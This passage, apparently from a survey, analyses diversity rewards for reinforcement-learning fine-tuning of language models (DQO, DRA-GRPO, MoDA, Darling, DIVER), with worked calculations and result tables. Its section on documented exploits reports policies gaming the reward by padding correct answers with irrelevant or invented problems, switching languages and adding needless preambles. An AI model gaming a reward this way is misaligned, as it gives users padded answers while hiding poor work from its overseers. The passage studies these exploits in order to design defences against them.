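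The same calculation probably explains why responses became much more varied and much worse when the DQO team gave the identity matrix a tenth of its normal weight. The change widens the gap between the highest and lowest possible credits in a group of four from 0.47 to 2.12, which makes the diversity term up to 4.5 times as strong with the same α.

Within each of groups A and B, all responses earn the same credit. GRPO's advantages would therefore be zero in both groups, and ranking one group above the other would not affect the policy. The choice of score affects training through groups whose responses earn different credit. An example is a group of five with two copies of answer X, two copies of answer Y at right angles to X, and one response Z that has a cosine of 0.5 with both.

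The mean distance is 0.625 for each copy of X and Y but only 0.5 for Z. If all five are of equal quality, a reward based on mean distance makes Z less likely, even though it is the rarest answer. The leave-one-out credit is 0.51 for Z and 0.38 for each of the others, so DQO makes Z more likely. Because of the two-cluster weakness, once two distant answers dominate during training, mean distance penalises any new answer that lies between them.

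The determinant also avoids the nearest-neighbour problem from the previous section, where a rare metaphor lost its advantage once it appeared twice. In that group of six river metaphors and two thief metaphors, each thief metaphor gets a credit of 0.35 and each river metaphor gets 0.23. If the two thief metaphors are identical, each still gets 0.30.

Volume can also fail to reward a distinct answer, because it measures the directions the embeddings cover rather than the number of distinct answers. If X and Y are at right angles, a further response anywhere in their plane raises det(L + I) to exactly 6, whether it copies X or blends X and Y evenly. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so a real response will rarely lie exactly in such a plane, but an answer that mostly recombines two others will still earn little more than a copy would.

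Chen, Liang and colleagues object to leave-one-out credit for a different reason. When several responses share a good idea, removing any one of them barely changes the group's score, so each receives little credit even though the idea benefits the whole group. They call this mutual masking. Their method for mathematics, which scores only the correct responses, instead uses Shapley values, which average a response's contribution over every order in which the group could be assembled.

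Suppose a group has three copies of one solution and a fourth solution whose embedding is at right angles to theirs. Leave-one-out credit is 0.29 for each copy and 0.69 for the fourth solution. The Shapley value is also 0.69 for the fourth solution, but it is 0.46 for each copy because each is sometimes added before the other two.

Although Shapley values thus penalise repetition less than leave-one-out credit does, they produced more varied solutions. When the team switched to leave-one-out credit, a language model's rating of the solutions' diversity fell from 2.58 to 2.17, and accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points. One possible reason, which a single ablation can't confirm, is that harsh penalties on a repeated solution also slow the spread of solutions that the policy has only just begun to find.

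### The city experiment

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues tested the two-cluster argument directly. They trained a model to recommend one city to visit and give a short reason, using either plain GRPO, DQO with its determinant, or DQO with mean distance instead. They then drew 100 recommendations from each trained model.

| Training | Cities named in 100 recommendations |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | Tokyo 97, New York 3 |
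| Mean distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 |
| Determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, and seven others once each |

With mean distance, two cities account for 85 of the 100 recommendations, as the argument predicts. The determinant yields 11 different cities, nearly three times as many as mean distance does.

The number of cities overstates the determinant's advantage, though, because seven of the 11 cities appeared only once. A fairer measure is the chance that two recommendations picked at random name different cities. Based on the counts, that chance is about 6% for plain GRPO, 62% for mean distance and 71% for the determinant. Most of the improvement comes from having any distance reward, and the determinant adds a smaller amount.

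The explanation is also less well supported than the counts. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the mean-distance result to two widely separated clusters, but New Orleans and Asheville are both in the southern United States, so it is odd that they would be the most distant pair. The responses included reasons as well as names, and the reasons may have created the distance. The experiment uses one prompt, and the paper reports one set of counts per method, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

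Fu and colleagues compared the same two kinds of score on a harder problem, in which the policy carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld. They described each attempt with hand-chosen features instead of an encoder, using either the types of action the policy took or the locations it visited. Before they added a diversity reward, the policy completed 91.6% of tasks.

Rewarding varied actions led to 91.6% success with the determinant and 86.8% with mean distance. Rewarding varied locations reversed the order, with 87.8% for the determinant and 90.5% for mean distance. Every version increased variety by the measure it trained on. Neither score was consistently better at preserving success, so the determinant's geometric advantage doesn't guarantee a better policy.

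### Marginal contributions without volume

Leave-one-out credit doesn't by itself cure the two-cluster weakness, because the result depends on the group score it starts from. If the score is the group's mean distance, D̄, then removing response i changes it by

Δᵢ = [2/(G − 2)] · (Dᵢ − D̄)

where Dᵢ is the response's own mean distance and the group size G is at least 3. The contribution is just the response's mean distance relative to the group's, multiplied by a constant. Fu and colleagues prove that the two give identical results once the training code standardises them within the group.

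Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, use this contribution to train a model that rewrites worked solutions for later fine-tuning. They halve the distances, count only the rewrites that pass a check for correctness and sound reasoning, and replace negative contributions with zero. In the previous section's group of three river metaphors and one thief metaphor, the thief metaphor would earn 0.05 and the river metaphors nothing. The reward therefore does not distinguish a fairly typical rewrite from an exact duplicate before GRPO subtracts the average. In the group of five above, Z would earn nothing, while the copies of X and Y would earn a small bonus.

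Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present *SetPO* as a departure from pairwise distance. SetPO takes each response's average similarity to the others, m, and scores the group by the average of −log(1 + m). It then adds each response's leave-one-out contribution to its advantage. They prove that a response's contribution falls whenever its similarity to any other response rises, and conclude that rarer responses earn more.

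In that proof, however, "rare" means dissimilar to the rest of the group rather than infrequent. In the group of five, Z is the least frequent answer, appearing only once, but its contribution is −0.048, while each copy of X or Y contributes 0.007. SetPO also scores group A above group B. The logarithm makes the relationship between similarity and reward only slightly nonlinear, so SetPO has the same weakness as mean distance.

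### DRA-GRPO and the frequency argument

Chen, Zhu and colleagues use the similarities to scale the reward instead of adding a separate term. In DRA-GRPO, a response with reward Rᵢ receives

Rᵢ / (sum of its cosines with every response in the group, including itself)

Suppose all four responses in a group are correct and earn a reward of 1. Three are copies, and the fourth has an embedding at right angles to theirs. Each copy has a total similarity of 3, so its reward falls to 1/3, while the unrelated response has a total of 1 and keeps its full reward. The unrelated response then has an advantage of 1.73 and each copy has −0.58, whereas plain GRPO would give all four an advantage of 0. A wrong response's reward stays at 0, however unusual the response is.

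The theory behind the division comes from survey statistics. If a survey contains three times as many people from one region as it should, analysts can give each of them a third of the weight. This method, called inverse propensity scoring, divides by the probability of selection. A policy similarly oversamples some solutions, which then contribute more often to the update. Chen, Zhu and colleagues argue that the sum of similarities estimates how densely the policy samples the region around a response. Dividing by that density would make every good solution count about equally, whether common or rare. In the example, the three copies together receive exactly 1, the same as the unrelated response.

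The argument holds only if the sum of cosines estimates density well, but it is only a rough estimate. A standard density estimate counts nearby samples and gives almost no weight to distant ones. Cosine similarity falls off slowly, so responses with different content still count heavily. In a group of G responses, the expected sum for a response with embedding e is 1 + (G − 1)(e · μ), which again depends on the policy only through its average embedding μ. The estimate is highest in the direction of μ, even if the policy never produces a response there.

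In the group of five, X and Y each appear twice and Z once, so a true correction for frequency would give Z twice the weight of each copy of X or Y. DRA-GRPO instead gives Z less weight than each copy, 0.33 against 0.40, because Z's similarities add up to 3 and each copy's add up to 2.5.

A separate problem is that the weights barely differ when all the cosines are high. This may well happen with solutions to the same mathematics problem, which share its quantities, notation and final answer. Suppose the three common solutions have cosines of 0.95 with one another and 0.85 with the rare one. Each common solution then has a weight of 0.267, and the rare one has a weight of 0.282. The common weight is only about 5% lower, when in theory it should be two-thirds lower because the common solution is three times as frequent. In a group of eight with every cosine between 0.85 and 0.95, no two weights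 can differ by more than about 10%.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation partly hides this. If all four solutions are correct, the advantages are still 1.73 and −0.58. But if the group also contains errors, most of the standard deviation comes from the reward gap between right and wrong solutions, and all the correct ones receive similar positive advantages. High cosines weaken DQO too. With three common solutions and one rare one, the rare solution's extra credit is 0.41 if the common ones are identical to each other and orthogonal to it. The extra credit falls to 0.08 if the cosine is 0.95 between common solutions and 0.85 between each of them and the rare one.

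DRA-GRPO may still be a useful penalty on redundancy, but its results aren't evidence that it corrects for sampling frequency. Chen, Zhu and colleagues also tried replacing the sum with a determinant-based measure of similarity. Average accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points, which suggests that the choice of group score made little difference in their setting. They prefer the sum because the determinant took 35 times as long to compute, but that is a weak reason at this scale, since the determinant still took less than two milliseconds per prompt.

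### Bonuses from the model's own hidden states

All of these methods except that of Fu and colleagues rely on a separate encoder. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, take the vectors from the language model itself. As a model processes text, it computes a long vector, called a hidden state, at each token. They average the last layer's hidden states over the whole response and compress the result to 512 numbers with a random projection, which they redraw at every training step. If hᵢ is the resulting vector for response i, its bonus is

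bᵢ = hᵢᵀ(λI + Σ hⱼhⱼᵀ)⁻¹hᵢ

The sum covers every response in the group, including i, and λ is a small stabilising constant. The bonus comes from linear regression, where it measures how poorly the data cover a new point. It lies between 0 and 1, and the training code adds a multiple of it to the outcome reward.

The formula is closely related to DQO's, though the two look different. If both methods used the same vectors and λ were 1, DQO's leave-one-out credit would equal −log(1 − bᵢ). A higher bonus would always mean a higher credit, so both methods would rank the responses in every group identically. In the group of five, Z has a bonus of 0.40 and each copy of X or Y has 0.32, so Z would also get the highest credit. The methods differ mainly in their choice of vectors.

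Hidden states are appealing because they may represent distinctions that a small encoder misses, but they make the quality of the bonus depend on the quality of the model. To test this without any training, Tuyls and colleagues sampled a large pool of responses to each problem, repeatedly picked the one with the highest bonus given those already chosen, and counted the picks needed to find a correct answer. The strongest models almost always needed fewer picks than with random selection, while the weakest gained nothing or did worse. The method also failed to help when they raised the sampling temperature to make the responses more random, probably because incoherent text also looks novel.

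*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* compares the language model's hidden states with separate encoders for selecting varied sets of responses. The hidden states matched a small encoder in several settings but did not consistently beat it. The study did not try every way of extracting them.

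## Combining the distance reward with quality, and how models exploit it

A model can most easily make an answer unlike the others by making it irrelevant. *Forty Shades of Blue* tests what happens when distance is the only goal. Its method, MoDA, gives each of the six responses in a group a different numbered role in the prompt and rewards distance between them. After training on distance alone, an 8-billion-parameter model gave answers to open-ended prompts with an average cosine distance of 0.993, so their embeddings were almost at right angles. With a role in the prompt, the model's average accuracy on seven standard tests fell from 56.6% before training to 10.7% after.

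Practical methods therefore combine distance with quality. How they combine the two determines how much quality a policy can give up for more distance and still increase its reward.

### Adding and multiplying

Let q be a response's quality score and d its distance from the rest of the group. The two simplest combinations are

added: q + λ · d

multiplied: q · d

If the distance reward is added to the quality score with weight λ, an extra 0.1 of distance raises the total reward by 0.1λ regardless of the answer's quality. If the two are multiplied, it raises the reward by 0.1q, where q is the quality score, so an answer of zero quality gains nothing by being unusual. Multiplication also needs no weight. Doubling every quality score doubles the multiplied rewards and keeps their order, whereas an added distance reward loses half its relative importance.

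However, the effect of multiplication depends on where the quality scale has its zero. Most reward models learn from pairs of responses in which one was preferred, so only the differences between their scores are meaningful. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change those differences, but it makes distance count for much more in the product. When a score is negative, a larger distance lowers the reward. At a quality of −2, for example, raising the distance from 0.5 to 1 lowers the reward from −1 to −2.

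Multiplication can also reward a worse response more than a better one. In the group of three river metaphors and one thief metaphor, let d be the share of the other responses that use a different metaphor. Then d is 1/3 for each river response and 1 for the thief response, so the thief response gets a higher reward than the river responses as long as its quality is more than a third of theirs.

Multiplying an outcome reward by the distance reward d can make correct answers less likely. Suppose a group of eight answers contains six correct solutions of a common kind with a d of 0.1, one rare correct solution with a d of 0.5, and one wrong answer. The multiplied rewards are 0.1, 0.5 and 0, and their mean is 0.14, so the six common solutions get negative advantages. Adding 0.1d to the reward of each correct answer instead gives rewards of 1.01, 1.05 and 0, with a mean of 0.89, so all seven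 correct solutions get positive advantages.

Li, Zhang and colleagues compared the two combinations in their training method, Darling, which replaces embedding distance with a classifier that labels responses as equivalent or not. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4o judged the model's answer better than a fixed opponent's, corrected for length.

| Reward used to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Win rate | Different answers out of ten |
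|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| Quality plus diversity | 53.2% | 5.23 |
| Quality times diversity | 55.2% | 5.49 |

Multiplication does better than addition on both measures, but including a diversity reward at all matters far more than how it is combined with quality. On the creative-writing prompts of a second benchmark, ArenaHard, addition led by 69.2% to 68.8%, well within the margin of error. Li, Zhang and colleagues preferred multiplication mainly because they didn't have to match the scales of the two rewards or tune a weight.

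Some of the gap may come from rescaling the two scores rather than from adding them. The team first put the scores on the same scale by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In a separate test, described below, they found that dividing rewards by their standard deviation can reduce both quality and diversity.

### How suddenly the balance tips

An added distance reward can work at one weight and ruin the model at another. *Forty Shades of Blue* includes this comparison, in which accuracy is again the average over seven tests with a role in the prompt:

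| Training reward | Average cosine distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 0.131 | 61.8% |
| Added distance, weight 1 | 0.204 | 68.0% |
| Added distance, weight 10 | 0.976 | 5.7% |
| Added distance, weight 100 | 0.970 | 5.4% |
| MoDA, which pays distance only above a quality threshold | 0.257 | 71.6% |

These figures can be compared only with one another, because the main results list a distance of 0.482 for MoDA. The weight of 10 would look very successful if distance were the only measure.

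A simple example shows how such a cliff can arise. Suppose the quality reward is 1 point higher for a good answer than for nonsense, and the distance reward, before it is multiplied by its weight λ, is 0.05 for sensible answers and 0.5 for nonsense. Switching to nonsense then loses 1 point of quality reward and gains 0.45λ of distance reward. With λ = 1 the switch lowers the total reward, and with λ = 10 it raises the total by 3.5 points. The gain equals the loss when λ is about 2.2, so a small change in the weight near that value can reverse which behaviour gets more reward.

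In DQO, the determinant method from the previous section, this balance depends on the diversity weight α and the weight on the identity matrix, which is normally 1. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues tried six combinations on Dolly, a collection of everyday instructions. The third column below shows the most a response can gain by being unlike the others in its group of four. It is α times the gap between the highest and lowest possible credit, calculated from the credit formula in the previous section.

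| α | Identity weight | Largest possible gain | Distinct four-word sequences | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.23 | 69% | 6.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 71% | 6.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 69% | 6.56 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 83% | 6.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 84% | 6.04 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.12 | 96% | 3.44 |

The bottom row shows the collapse described in the previous section, with quality at little more than half its default level. On this task the two settings act almost as one, since combinations with similar largest gains produced similar variety. Quality holds up until the largest gain reaches about 1 and has collapsed by 2.12. During training, the team divides quality scores by an empirical maximum, so few can exceed 1. The collapse therefore comes after the largest possible gain from diversity exceeds most of the reward available for quality, as in the invented example, though the exact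 tipping point is unclear because only one setting collapsed.

The quality scores in this table can't be compared with those elsewhere in the paper. The default setting scores 6.56 here but 5.92 in three other tables, although the diversity figures and best-of-ten quality scores are almost identical. The model trained on quality alone scores 5.65 in two of those three tables, so DQO improves on it by 0.27, not the 0.91 obtained by subtracting from 6.56. In one of those two tables, raising α from 1 to 2 lowers quality from 5.92 to 5.42, which is worse than training on quality alone. Increasing the group size from four responses to eight raises the share of distinct four-word sequences from 69% to 79% but lowers quality to 5.64.

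The single dial doesn't carry over to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. An α of 5 with the full identity matrix gave 77.7% accuracy, slightly above plain GRPO's 76.8%. An α of 1 with an identity weight of 0.1 gave 73.3%, even though its largest possible gain is a little smaller. Solutions to the same problem probably have similar embeddings, and a small identity weight magnifies differences between similar responses the most. In the earlier example of three common solutions and one rare one, all with high cosine similarity to one another, reducing the identity weight to 0.1 raises the rare solution's extra credit from 0.08 to 0.59. The setting with 73.3% accuracy did raise the chance that at least one of ten attempts was correct, from 91.2% at the default setting to 93.9%.

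### Why small distances can cause large updates

Because GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, a carefully chosen distance weight can lose its effect.

Suppose all eight responses to a mathematics problem are correct. Seven have a distance of 0.10 and one has a distance of 0.11, and the code adds 0.1 times the distance to the outcome reward. Seven responses then earn 1.010 and one earns 1.011. After subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation, their advantages are −0.38 and 2.65. Plain GRPO assigns the same advantages when one response is correct and seven are wrong, so a trivial difference in distance pushes the policy as hard as being the only correct answer in the group.

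When every response in a group is correct, lowering the distance weight λ makes no difference. Each response earns 1 + λd, where d is its distance. Subtracting the mean removes the 1, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ. In a group of four correct and four wrong responses, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so the same difference in distance changes an advantage by only 0.002. The distance reward therefore has the most effect in groups where correctness provides no training signal, and these groups become more common as the policy improves.

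That might be acceptable if the distances were reliable, since the reward is meant to break ties in favour of rare answers, but they are noisy. Li, Zhang and colleagues treat each reward as a true value plus a random error. If the true values in a group have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the errors one of 0.03, then 90% of the variance is error. Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't change that share, but it gives this group as much influence on the policy as a group with large, real differences. Without the division, the group would have almost no influence.

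Removing the division from Darling raised the number of different answers out of ten from 3.35 to 5.49 and the win rate from 51.6% to 55.2%. Removing it from plain GRPO raised the win rate from 48.7% to 52.6%, but the number of different answers only from 2.08 to 2.28. The first comparison in this section, between quality alone at 48.7% and Darling at 55.2%, therefore combines the effects of switching to Darling and removing the division. With the division removed from both, Darling's lead in win rate shrinks from 6.4 points to 2.6, though its lead in different answers remains large, at 5.49 to 2.28.

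For mathematics with outcome rewards, Li, Zhang and colleagues found that the division neither helped nor harmed. That may not hold for embedding distances, which almost never tie. In a group of eight responses, Darling's classifier can only produce diversity scores in steps of one seventh, so two responses either tie or differ by at least that much.

### Exploits that researchers have documented

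Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. A distance reward is prone to it because changes to an answer can move its embedding without adding anything for the reader.

When Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues trained DQO on GSM8K with an outcome reward, the policy learned to solve the problem first, which earned the outcome reward, and then add irrelevant text, which made the response unlike the others. In one example, it correctly works out how many coins a character has, then starts on a multiple-choice question about powers of 5. The extra text didn't lower the outcome reward, which depended only on the final answer.

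They tried to prevent this by multiplying the diversity term by the cosine between the embeddings of the prompt and the response, so that text unrelated to the question would earn less. The policy switched to padding its responses with text on the same subject. For example, after calculating the length of Bobby's breaks at work, it made up and solved a new problem about how long Bobby walks his dog. Similarity to the prompt measures whether text is on topic, and on-topic text is easy to produce. The paper gives one example of each exploit but doesn't report how often they occurred.

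Models can also exploit a diversity reward when wrong answers can earn it. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of giving a diversity reward on mathematics problems. Their method, DIVER, measures diversity without embeddings, using either BLEU, a score of how many word sequences two texts share, or the share of a response's formulas that appear in no other response. When wrong answers could earn the reward, whether alone or along with correct ones, responses grew extremely long and test accuracy fell sharply. Adding a length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy stayed poor. Giving the reward only to correct answers avoided both problems.

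Dividing by the standard deviation probably contributed. If all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, plain GRPO gives each an advantage of zero. Once wrong answers can earn a diversity reward, their scores differ, and the division turns even small differences into a full-sized update. Training would then push the policy towards the wrong answer least like the others on the problems where it has the most to learn.

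Hu, Zhang and colleagues also offer a proof that their reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but the proof doesn't hold. It relies on a classic result about rewards equal to the change in some quantity at each step. Over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel and leave the final one, which here is the diversity of the finished response. The result requires that final value to be the same however the response ends, and in DIVER it isn't. Two correct answers that used to be equally good now earn different totals, so the best policy changes. The ablation is a better guide than the theorem, because if the reward did leave the best policy unchanged, giving it to wrong answers would be much less dangerous.

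A third exploit appeared when Li, Zhang and colleagues replaced their classifier with the share of a response's four-word sequences that no other response contained. On mathematics problems, the policy often raised this share without adding any new mathematics, by switching to another language or remarking on how difficult the problem was. Average accuracy fell to 22.5%, against 23.4% for plain GRPO.

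Rewarding embedding distance doesn't stop a model from switching languages instead of varying its ideas. MoDA includes a penalty for answering in the wrong language, and *Forty Shades of Blue* reports that in some cases quality drops without it because the model mixes languages. With GLM-4-9B as the starting model, the problem was severe enough that the team raised the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 10 or 100 (the paper gives both figures). Switching languages probably earns reward because the encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, was trained mainly on English, so it may place a translation far from the original.

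The same model also learned to open its answers with needless preambles such as "As a model…". Its quality score on NoveltyBench, the benchmark that counts different answers, fell from 4.14 before training to 2.74 after. Deleting the preambles raised the score to 3.30, so they account for about 40% of the loss.

### The length confound

Length can distort diversity scores even when the model doesn't appear to be gaming them. The simplest measure of varied wording divides the number of different words in a text by its total word count. A ten-word sentence may contain no repeats, but a 500-word story has to reuse "the" and "and", so it scores lower no matter how inventive it is.

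Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse, not Short*, reimplemented Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. The winner is the most diverse of the high-quality responses, and the loser is the least diverse of the low-quality ones. Their version measured diversity by entropy, which is higher when the model finds a text less predictable. In the 3,000 pairs it selected, the winning stories were on average 49.9 words shorter than the losing ones, although the prompt asked for only five sentences. Across all 200,000 pairs before selection, the average difference was less than one word. A model trained on the selected pairs could therefore learn to write shorter stories rather than more inventive ones.

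A quality score doesn't necessarily correct this. ArmoRM, the reward model in that study, also tended to give shorter texts higher scores. The reward model used in MoDA instead gives higher scores to long answers, even when the prompt needs a short one. Combining quality with diversity can reinforce a length bias in either direction.

Some embedding-based measures favour longer texts. Deshpande and colleagues evaluated stories with Divergent Semantic Integration (DSI), the average cosine distance between the embeddings of the words in a text. Earlier research had found that longer stories score higher on DSI. DSI measures the spread within one text, whereas a distance reward compares separate responses, so this finding doesn't show which way length would bias a distance reward. It does show that using embeddings instead of word counts doesn't necessarily prevent a length effect.

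Deshpande and colleagues tried to fix this by matching story lengths in the training data. They had the model write a story and then redraft it under instructions to avoid repetition. They kept a pair only if the redraft was more diverse and of higher quality than the first draft, scored at least as well as the median first draft, and differed in length by at most five words. The redrafts they kept were on average only 1.35 words shorter than their first drafts, yet the trained models still wrote longer stories than before. They suspect that too many of the remaining pairs consisted of long stories.

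The same doubt therefore applies to part of their own result. Llama-3.1-8B's DSI score rose from 0.8515 to 0.8581, and some of that increase could come from the extra length. However, most measures of vocabulary still improved when they ranked each story's diversity only among stories with the same number of words. In a separate test, four people compared stories from the trained and original models. Each picked the trained model's story as more diverse at least half the time, though two of them were involved in the study.

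Answer length also affects judgements of quality. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the model trained with the word-sequence reward, which is easier to exploit than Darling's, had the higher raw win rate, 66.5% to 65.3%. After the benchmark corrected for the judge's preference for longer answers, Darling led by 55.2% to 53.8%.

### Defences and what they leave open

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues report that padding disappeared when they used a reward model, which scores the irrelevant additions along with the answer. However, a program can then no longer check whether an answer is right, and a learned score has its own weaknesses. Scoring the whole response helps only if the reward model penalizes padding, and DQO's reward model comes from the same Skywork family as the one that didn't penalize GLM's preambles.

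Giving the distance reward only to correct answers preserves the reliability of the program's check. DIVER does this, as do Wang and colleagues in their system for rewriting worked solutions. DIVER measures a correct answer's distance from the whole group, so the answer can get a bonus for differing from wrong answers. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing valid rewrites only with one another, and they give no distance reward if fewer than two are valid.

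Neither version would stop DQO's padding, because the rule guards against gaining distance by giving up correctness, and the padded responses were correct. As further safeguards, DIVER caps the diversity reward and shrinks its weight during training. But it keeps GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the shrinking weight cancels out in a group where every answer is correct. The cap still has an effect there, since responses that reach it earn the same bonus.

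Open-ended answers are not simply right or wrong, so methods for them need a quality gate, a rule that pays the distance reward only to responses that are good enough. MoDA sets its threshold separately for each prompt. Before training, the initial model writes five answers, and the reward model scores them. The threshold is

lowest score + a · (highest score − mean score)

where a is a constant. If the five scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and a is 0.5, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 · 3, or 3.5, and four of the five original answers would pass. A response that scores 3.4 earns no distance reward, and one that scores 3.6 earns all of it. Responses on both sides still receive a separate quality reward, which rises steeply near the threshold and then levels off.

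The gate allows MoDA to use a distance weight of 100, the same weight that left the ungated version with 5.4% accuracy. It also makes quality depend heavily on the threshold. Because the quality reward levels off while distance keeps its large weight, the model gains little by improving a response already well above the threshold, and a mediocre but unusual response can outscore a better one. Responses that exploit a flaw in the reward model also pass the gate, as GLM's preambles did.

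*GARDO* (2025), a method for training image generators, uses the group's average quality as its threshold. It computes advantages from quality first, then multiplies only the positive ones by each image's distance to its nearest neighbour. Images of below-average quality gain nothing from being unusual, and there is no weight to tune. But because the threshold depends on the group, if all the images are poor, the better ones are still rewarded for being unusual. The method also can't distinguish between images when all of them have the same quality, because every advantage is then zero and stays zero when multiplied by a distance.

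A logistic gate would replace MoDA's sudden threshold with a gradual one. It multiplies the distance reward by

1 / (1 + exp(−z))

where z is the response's score minus the threshold, divided by a chosen width. A response exactly at the threshold receives half the distance reward, one that is two widths above receives 88%, and one that is two widths below receives 12%. Small errors in the quality score then cause small changes in reward. MoDA applies a curve of the same shape to its quality reward but keeps a hard threshold for distance. There is a good reason for that at its settings. With a distance weight of 100, a response two widths below the threshold would still have an effective weight of 12, more than the weight of 10 that wrecked the ungated model. A logistic gate therefore needs a narrow width or a much smaller weight.

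Length penalties are easy to add but crude. MoDA's starts only after 512 tokens, so it doesn't penalise a short preamble to a one-line answer. A stricter limit would penalise long answers even when the prompt deserves them, and a distance reward can also make answers too terse, as a later section describes. DIVER's length penalty failed for a more basic reason. It removed the visible symptom, but wrong answers could still earn a reward for being different, and the policy kept producing them.

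## Whether embedding distance tracks different answers

A distance reward helps only if responses with distant embeddings are also ones a reader or solver would count as different. Padding, language switching and needless preambles all raise embedding distance without giving the reader another answer. Tone and presentation also change embeddings, so ordinary responses that don't exploit the reward can have the same problem. Distance picks out different content and methods more often than chance, but in the most direct test on mathematics, summarising the solutions before embedding them worked better than embedding them directly.

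### Ways two responses can differ

| Kind of difference | Example | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Go by train" and "Take the train" | Almost nobody |
| Style | A story told in letters and the same story told as a police report | Readers of fiction, but rarely someone who wants advice |
| Length | One sentence and one page | Someone who asked for a particular length |
| Content | Advice to take the train and advice to postpone the trip | Anyone who wants ideas, recommendations or stories |
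| Method | Counting the cases directly and subtracting the unwanted cases from the total | A solver whose first approach may fail |
| Final answer | 12 and 15 | A solver who can check several attempts |

Two responses usually differ in several of these ways at once, and a distance reward increases with their combined difference. Rewarding some of these differences may be deliberate. Chung and colleagues, for instance, used a separate style encoder to encourage stories to vary in style. But a change of tone doesn't help a model solve a problem.

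*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) separates diversity of form, meaning little overlap in vocabulary, from diversity of content, which requires each sentence to offer a different perspective on the same input. Drifting to an unrelated topic therefore doesn't count as content diversity, but cosine distance doesn't require answers to stay on topic.

The choice of encoder largely determines which of these differences the distance reflects. *emb-diversity* (2026), a software tool with 22 measures of embedding diversity, applies the same formulas to meaning, style, language and speaker by changing only the encoder. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a general encoder for theme, a classifier for emotion and a style encoder for style to compare fiction by people with fiction by models. Each of its results covers one kind of difference,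 whereas a distance reward usually combines them in a single number.

### What encoders learn to separate

Developers usually train encoders on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. Training moves the embeddings of each pair closer together and away from those of other texts in the same batch. Most of those other texts are about unrelated subjects, so an encoder can do well by recognising the subject. Some developers add near misses, which share a subject but differ in meaning. These teach the encoder only the distinctions that the developers included.

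Responses to one prompt share a subject, so their embeddings share a large component. Suppose that this common component makes up a fraction s of each embedding's squared length, and that the rest, at right angles to it, is specific to the response. If the specific parts of two responses have a cosine of c, the distance between the responses is

(1 − s) · (1 − c)

With s = 0.7, two responses whose specific parts are at right angles are only 0.3 apart. This compression shrinks every distance by the same factor, so it doesn't change which response in a group is the most unusual. The content of the specific part matters more. It may reflect tone and layout more than the conclusion, because tone and layout affect every sentence of a response, while a different conclusion may take up only one.

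A small change in wording can also reverse an answer. "Pay off the loan before you invest" and "Don't pay off the loan before you invest" give opposite advice. "Clear your debts first and leave the stock market for later" agrees with the first sentence but shares few of its words. An encoder that has mainly learned to recognise topics may place the first sentence closer to its contradiction than to its paraphrase. Changing a name or a number carries the same risk, particularly in a long response where everything else stays the same. The training method gives reason to expect these errors, but their frequency will depend on the encoder.

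*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a benchmark of 21 diversity measures, shows that results depend on the encoder. It embeds the same natural texts with two general-purpose encoders and one style encoder. As expected, the measures couldn't capture diversity of meaning with the style encoder. The rankings could also change between encoders meant for the same purpose. The paper recommends checking that an encoder responds to the intended kind of difference, which a team could do before using the encoder in a reward.

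### Agreement with human judgement

On short texts, a sentence encoder matched human-grounded diversity labels better than a rival measure did. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) introduces the rival measure, which is based on how poorly a language model predicts each response given the others. The paper compares the two on sets of responses that Tevet and Berant published in 2021, labelled as high or low diversity. A measure's score is the best accuracy that any single cut-off can achieve in separating the two kinds of set. The new measure scored between 3.7 and 21.0 percentage points below the encoder.

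The comparison on one dataset is unfair to the new measure because the low-diversity sets are paraphrases of dramatic endings, which are hard for a language model to predict even though they all mean the same thing. Encoders are also trained on a task close to distinguishing paraphrases from endings with different meanings. Their success on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that they can distinguish long solutions that differ in one important step.

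Human ratings are an imperfect standard too. Tevet and Berant found that people's judgements of diversity often mix in the quality of the text, which is why *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* collects its ratings from a language model. But a language model can make the same mistake. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) reports cosine distances from two encoders alongside a language model's separate ratings of diversity in content, surface form and perspective. The language model often rated low-quality responses as less diverse on all three, so when its ratings of poor responses disagree with the embeddings, the ratings may be wrong.

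### How often distance finds a different method

Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, tested whether distance can find solutions that use different strategies. For each of 100 mathematics problems with at least ten solutions, every selection method chose the pair it scored as most different, and a language model judged whether the two solutions used different strategies.

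Their own measure, also called Reasoning Path Divergence, compares solutions step by step. A language model first summarises each solution in three to five steps, leaving out specific numbers and narrative. An encoder then embeds the steps. For solutions with m and n steps, where m is the smaller number, the score is

D = (1/m) · Σ minⱼ d(aᵢ, bⱼ), summed over the m steps of the shorter solution

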